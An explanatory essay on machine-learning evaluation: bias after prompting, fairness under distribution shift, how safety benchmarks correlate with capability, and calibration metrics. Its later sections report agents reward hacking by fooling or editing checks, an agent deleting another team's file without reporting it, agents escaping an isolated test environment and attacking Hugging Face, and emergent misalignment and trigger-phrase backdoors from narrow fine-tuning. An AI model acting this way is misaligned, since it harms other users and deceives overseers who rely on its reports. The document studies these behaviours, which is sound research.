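Many users of current language models only write prompts and do no fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by a team at Apple, reports that a model's biases before and after prompting correlate at 0.94 or more for gender when the task is to interpret pronouns. For question answering, the correlations are at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. Prompts meant to reduce bias did not do so consistently. High correlations are to be expected, since prompting does not change the model's weights.

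### Fairness in a new hospital

A model can also lose its fairness without further training, when a hospital uses it on different patients. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 12,024 American cases to identify skin conditions from photographs. They counted an answer as right if the condition was among the network's top three guesses. On American test cases, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

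For example, suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. In one hospital, half of the ill patients in every age group have severe cases, so the model detects 70% of both young and old patients who are ill. In another hospital, 80% of the young patients who are ill have severe cases, but only 20% of the old ones do. There, the same model detects 82% of the young patients who are ill and 58% of the old ones.

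If the second hospital had more old patients, with the same mix of severe and mild cases, both rates would still be 70%. In general, a gap in error rates stays the same if, within each group, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both places. For independence, the feature distribution has to match within each group as a whole.

Schrouff and colleagues developed statistical tests that use a small sample from the new site to find what has changed. In the skin data, everything had changed. The Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more common among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. For one skin condition in older women, a typical case had five photographs instead of three. None of the assumptions that would guarantee fairness held.

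They also predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, training on data from general units and testing on the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but it affected different age groups. Predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were relatively poor in the general units and relatively good in the cardiac units.

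The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. The same adjustment widened the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4 points, probably in part because it favoured patients who were already better served.

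## Capability and safety benchmarks in language models

Developers publish scores for new language models on dozens of benchmarks. Some measure capability, such as mathematics or general knowledge. Others measure properties that developers count as safety, such as truthfulness, lack of bias or resistance to misuse. If safety scores rise with capability, a company can improve them by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

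### One capability score from many benchmarks

Their method has three steps:

1. They ran every model on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models.
2. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Its value for a model is that model's capability score.
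3. They turned every safety benchmark round where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores, which compares the models' ranks instead of the scores themselves.

For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

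An invented example with two capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks shows the calculation. When only two benchmarks go into the component and they are positively correlated, each gets a weight of 1/√2.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Moral knowledge | Lack of bias | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 20% | −1.40 | 55% | 62% | 80% |
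| X | 50% | 10% | −1.21 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 1.21 | 75% | 58% | 70% |
| Z | 70% | 40% | 1.40 | 70% | 66% | 50% |

Model W is 1.34 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 0.63 below average in mathematics, so its capability score is −(1.34 + 0.63)/√2 = −1.40. The models rank in the same order on moral knowledge as on capability, except that Y and Z swap places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation with capability is 0 for lack of bias and −0.8 for resistance to flattery, where W and Z swap places. Four models are far too few to draw conclusions from, since one random ordering in six would give a correlation of 0.8 or more.

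Ren and colleagues separately analysed 26 chat models, which were post-trained for conversation, and 27 base models. A single component accounted for 71% of the variation in capability among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability is about as closely related to it as another capability benchmark would be. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

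### Which safety scores rise with capability

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over a common misconception | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBQ, clear context | Answers correctly when the text settles the question | 0.77 | 0.84 |
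| BBQ, ambiguous context | Avoids stereotypes when the text does not settle it | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

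The results were similar for the amount of computing used in training, which the researchers could estimate for 21 chat models. It had a correlation of 0.82 with ETHICS, 0.83 with TruthfulQA and −0.67 with sycophancy.

The two halves of BBQ measure different things. Suppose a text says that a man of 80 and a man of 25 both tried to book a taxi with a phone app, and the question is which of them had trouble. In the clear version, the text adds that the younger man could not work the app, so the question mostly tests reading. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that the text gives too little information, and a model that names the older man has relied on a stereotype. A developer who reports only the clear version as a measure of bias is mainly reporting reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, prominent developers have done this, although the BBQ paper presents the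 clear version only as a comparison for the ambiguous one.

Liang and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they ran 30 models on BBQ. The three most accurate models, with 89.5%, 48.4% and 44.9%, were the only ones whose biases in ambiguous contexts matched common social prejudices. The other models leaned the opposite way, and all of them scored below 40%, where guessing among BBQ's three answers would get about a third right. Perhaps a model has to understand the question fairly well before a stereotype can affect its answer. But three models are weak evidence, and among the base models in the table, more capable ones did better on the ambiguous questions.

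Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave often do not. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is wrong in a described situation, and a sycophancy test measures whether it agrees with a user who holds a particular view. The distinction fits the table fairly well, although the correlation varies across the parts of ETHICS, from 0.75 for utilitarian judgements to 0.39 for judgements about duties. The researchers advise measuring the correlation for each new benchmark instead of relying on the distinction.

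Some negative correlations between capability and safety scores are nearly automatic. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm, and the researchers counted lower accuracy as safer. Models with more general knowledge tend to know more about these subjects too, so their safety scores fall unless developers remove that knowledge.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

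Calibration is the clearest example of two measures with the same purpose giving very different results. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which is squared loss. Across the chat models, better Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. When Ren and colleagues instead used the root-mean-square difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, the correlation was only 0.20. For image classifiers, the correlation was 0.99 using the Brier score and 0.15 using the root-mean-square difference.

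Treat each answer as simply right or wrong, and let c be the model's confidence in it. Let a(c) be the share of answers with confidence c that are right. Expected squared loss splits in the same way as for a forecast of a single event:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, the refinement term, is the loss that would remain if the model were perfectly calibrated. This term shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is right more than half the time at each confidence level.

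Suppose that each of four models has the same confidence in all its answers:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Miscalibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.24 | 0.2425 |
| 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0.0225 | 0.21 | 0.2325 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 100% | 10 points | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |

The Brier score improves with each increase in accuracy, but the rank correlation between calibration error and accuracy is zero. The last model has by far the best Brier score even though it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. This is partly because the Brier score squares the calibration gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01, which is much smaller than the refinement term.

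The Brier score is still suitable for comparing two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence. Temperature scaling, for instance, does not affect accuracy, so a large improvement in the score reflects better probabilities. When different models are compared, the score mostly shows which one is more accurate. For the same reason, squared loss can keep falling during development while calibration stays the same or gets worse. A lower proper loss means the probabilities are better overall, but the improvement may come entirely from refinement rather than calibration.

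### Fairness as accuracy on altered text

Liang and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness, while the table of benchmarks shows low figures for bias. Differences in what the teams measured explain most of this apparent conflict. Liang and colleagues' main fairness measure was accuracy on altered questions, for example with a different dialect or with the gender of the people changed. A model's score therefore depends on how many of the original questions it could answer and what share of those answers remain correct after the change.

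Take five invented models, and suppose that a question counts towards the fairness score only if the model gets both versions right:

| Accuracy on original questions | Share of right answers that survive | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 88% | 44.0% |
| 60% | 95% | 57.0% |
| 70% | 90% | 63.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 72.0% |

The fairness score is the product of accuracy and the share of answers that hold up. It has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, even though that share has a correlation of exactly zero with accuracy. The models differ by 40 points in accuracy and by only seven in the share that holds up, so differences in accuracy largely determine the score. We would therefore expect a strong correlation even if more accurate models were no fairer in the sense most people care about.

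AdvGLUE, one of the robustness benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested, consists of questions from an older benchmark, GLUE, with added typing errors, replaced words and distracting sentences. Among the chat models, its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered GLUE questions, so the alterations did not weaken the correlation. For a later version with stronger attacks, the correlation was 0.46.

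Liang and colleagues also compared groups directly where the data identified them, with different results. OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, was the most accurate of the 30 models at predicting the text of tweets, but its loss was 40% higher on tweets in African American English (2.114 bits per byte) than on tweets in White English (1.506). They found consistent gaps between groups in all the models. On a test of recognising toxic comments, OPT's accuracy was nearly the same for comments that mentioned black people (51.3%) and white people (50.8%). After the researchers altered the comments, it fell to 8.8% for those that mentioned black people and 24.3% for those that mentioned white people. Neither overall accuracy nor a comparison of the two groups on unaltered text would have shown this difference.

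Capability also differs from performance on the training objective. Liang and colleagues found that, across model families, loss on the Pile, a large collection of text, was a poor predictor of accuracy on their tasks. The comparison is uneven because only some of the models had trained on the Pile. But the models with the lowest loss on the Pile also tended to have the lowest loss on tweets and on varieties of English from different countries, and they were not the most accurate on the tasks. One likely reason is that the most accurate model had been instruction-tuned, which changes how a model responds to questions without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

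### How much a correlation across models can establish

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability and not a separate safety property. That suspicion is reasonable, but the correlation could also arise because capability itself improves the property, or because the developers with the most computing power also put the most work into safety training.

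Comparing base and chat models helps to separate these explanations. Base models have not gone through safety training, so safety training cannot explain the correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability among them. More capable base models were, however, much worse at resisting jailbreaks (a correlation of −0.79), presumably because they had not been trained to refuse and were better at producing the harmful answer. Among chat models, this correlation weakened to −0.31. If developers train their models on the property a benchmark measures, and some do it more thoroughly than others, scores will depend more on the developer and less on capability, and the correlation can change with the next round of models.

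The 26 chat models come from only eight developers, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. Those eight share most of their training data and post-training, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence that a property changes with capability. Even if all 26 were independent, a correlation of 0.29 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, and a correlation of 0.82 would have one of about 0.6 to 0.9. The strong correlations are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but where the measured correlation for bias is weak, the true one could easily be zero or moderately large. The correlations for BBQ's ambiguous questions and for CrowS-Pairs also change sign between base and chat models, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from them.

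The choice of models can even determine whether a correlation is positive or negative, as an example from image classification shows. Across 63 mostly adversarially trained ImageNet networks, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between ordinary accuracy and resistance to small malicious changes. Yet among the robust models that Bunzel compared from a public leaderboard, the two tend to rise together. About 50 of the 63 networks are copies of four designs, which their developers trained against attackers of different strengths, so the negative correlation mainly reflects the accuracy each design loses as the attacker gets stronger. The leaderboard models differ widely in data and size.

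*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tried to remove the influence of the training algorithm by grouping models by algorithm and subtracting each group's average from every measure. For most pairs of measures, R² was then below 0.2, which means a correlation weaker than about 0.45. Calibration and robustness to shifts in the data were still positively correlated on all three datasets. These were not language models, and subtracting the group averages also narrows the range of accuracies, which by itself lowers correlations. Still, the result suggests that good properties occur together in large part because some training methods are better than others.

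### Low correlations and poor benchmarks

Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers design safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, so that a high score requires work on safety itself. They add that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The easiest way to produce a low correlation is to measure badly. A test that scored models at random, for example, would have a correlation of about zero with both capability and safety.

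Partial noise has a milder version of the same effect. If chance errors in a benchmark are unrelated to capability, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that would appear again if someone repeated the test. (This holds for ordinary correlations, and roughly for Spearman's.) Suppose the property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability but only a quarter of the benchmark's variation is repeatable. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, right at the limit below which the researchers call a correlation low.

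There is good evidence that many bias benchmarks are unreliable, or at least that they measure different things under one name. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) examined tests that give a language model the beginning of a text and measure bias in how it continues. Paraphrasing the prompts changed how well the tests agreed. Searching for combinations of reworded prompts improved agreement in several cases, but not between the benchmarks BOLD and HolisticBias. Rewording can't remove the difference between these two, because they cover different groups. For gender, BOLD covers only American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias covers groups such as transgender and non-binary people.

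Question format can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model does. Liang and colleagues tested OPT on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Its accuracy was 79.1% when they presented each answer separately, which puts it among the most accurate models, but 30.2% when they listed the answers together as in an exam, which is close to guessing.

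A correlation can also be low because most models score near the maximum. On MoralChoice, another test of moral judgement, most models scored close to 100%, so small chance differences determined their ranks. The Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences. MACHIAVELLI measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games. More capable chat models did worse on one of its measures, with a correlation of −0.50, but scores hardly differed between models, so this trend may have little practical importance.

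### Cheating by current agents

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now more than two years old. Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when an automatic check finds that it has completed a task. The reward is the training objective, but developers want the agent to actually complete the task. An agent that raises its reward by fooling the check is reward hacking.

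Suppose honest work passes the check 60% of the time and a trick, such as editing the check itself, passes 95% of the time. Training will favour the trick. If the developer catches the trick with probability d and subtracts a penalty of k each time, its expected reward becomes 0.95 − dk, which is below 0.60 only if dk is more than 0.35. With a penalty of 1, the developer has to catch more than 35% of attempts to make the trick less rewarding than honest work.

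The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

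| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its real rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol. But uncertainty of this size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. All of these models are capable and sold for similar work, so differences this large suggest that developers' training choices matter a lot. The newer models from Anthropic and Google cheated less than the older ones in the table. This could be because they are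 more capable or because both companies started to train against cheating, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the rates alone.

A low cheating rate may reflect either successful prevention or a lack of skill, since an agent has to notice a loophole before it can use it. Across a wide enough range of models, cheating could first rise with capability and then fall as developers learn to prevent it, and a single correlation would not show this pattern.

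A model that does well on one test of conduct may do badly on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it often guesses when it does not know a fact. It was also not the most resistant model in another of Gray Swan's tests, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), followed by the Claude models, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%).

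Measured cheating rates also depend on how testers detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if the rules explicitly prohibit it or it falls outside the permitted scope of the task. It uses a language model to read everything an agent did and label the violations. Since this monitor can miss some, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. The monitor might also miss more of one model's violations than another's, which would distort comparisons between them. If two agents both cheat in 20% of runs, and the monitor catches 90% of the cases for one and 50% for the other, their measured rates are 18% and 10%.

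This kind of cheating has also happened outside a controlled test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to cheat the benchmark's automatic scoring.

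### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

All the correlations above compare finished models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) show more directly how training for one narrow purpose can change unrelated behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain no opinions about people or AI and no instructions to behave badly elsewhere.

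The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

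- The researchers fine-tuned the same model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect.
- They kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. This also prevented the effect. The model learned to write the same kind of code in both cases, so what mattered was apparently that the original examples show an assistant harming a user who has not asked for it.
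- They compared the result with a model that they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. That model complied with such requests far more often, but it was much less likely to volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a simple loss of safeguards.

In a further experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally without it. A developer who tested this model without knowing the phrase would not see the misaligned answers.

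Each comparison starts from the same model and changes only the training examples, so the difference is an effect of the training in the sense that König and colleagues define. The result is also a case of underspecification. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged would have low loss on the code examples, and so would one that has become more willing to harm people in general. Training moved the model some way towards the second.

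In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task to see whether training could reach a solution that fits the examples equally well but leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. They found no strong case of a run with better behaviour overall and a similar or lower training loss. With image classifiers, by contrast, changing the random seed was enough to produce quite different models with the same accuracy. A harmless solution may still exist that these schedules did not reach.

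They also compared the network's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the unrelated evaluation questions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts something the model uses in many contexts, much as changing one weight in a linear classifier affects every input that contains the corresponding feature.

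After narrow fine-tuning, some questions bring out far more misaligned answers than others. Part of this pattern seems to exist before the fine-tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. This worked with both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. A developer might use such predictions to decide which questions to test first, but they do not show what in the earlier training made those questions vulnerable.

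Similarly, research that Anthropic published in August 2026, which Faisal summarises, found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious forms of misalignment. These models found ways to cheat themselves while training for a higher reward, without anyone choosing harmful examples for them.
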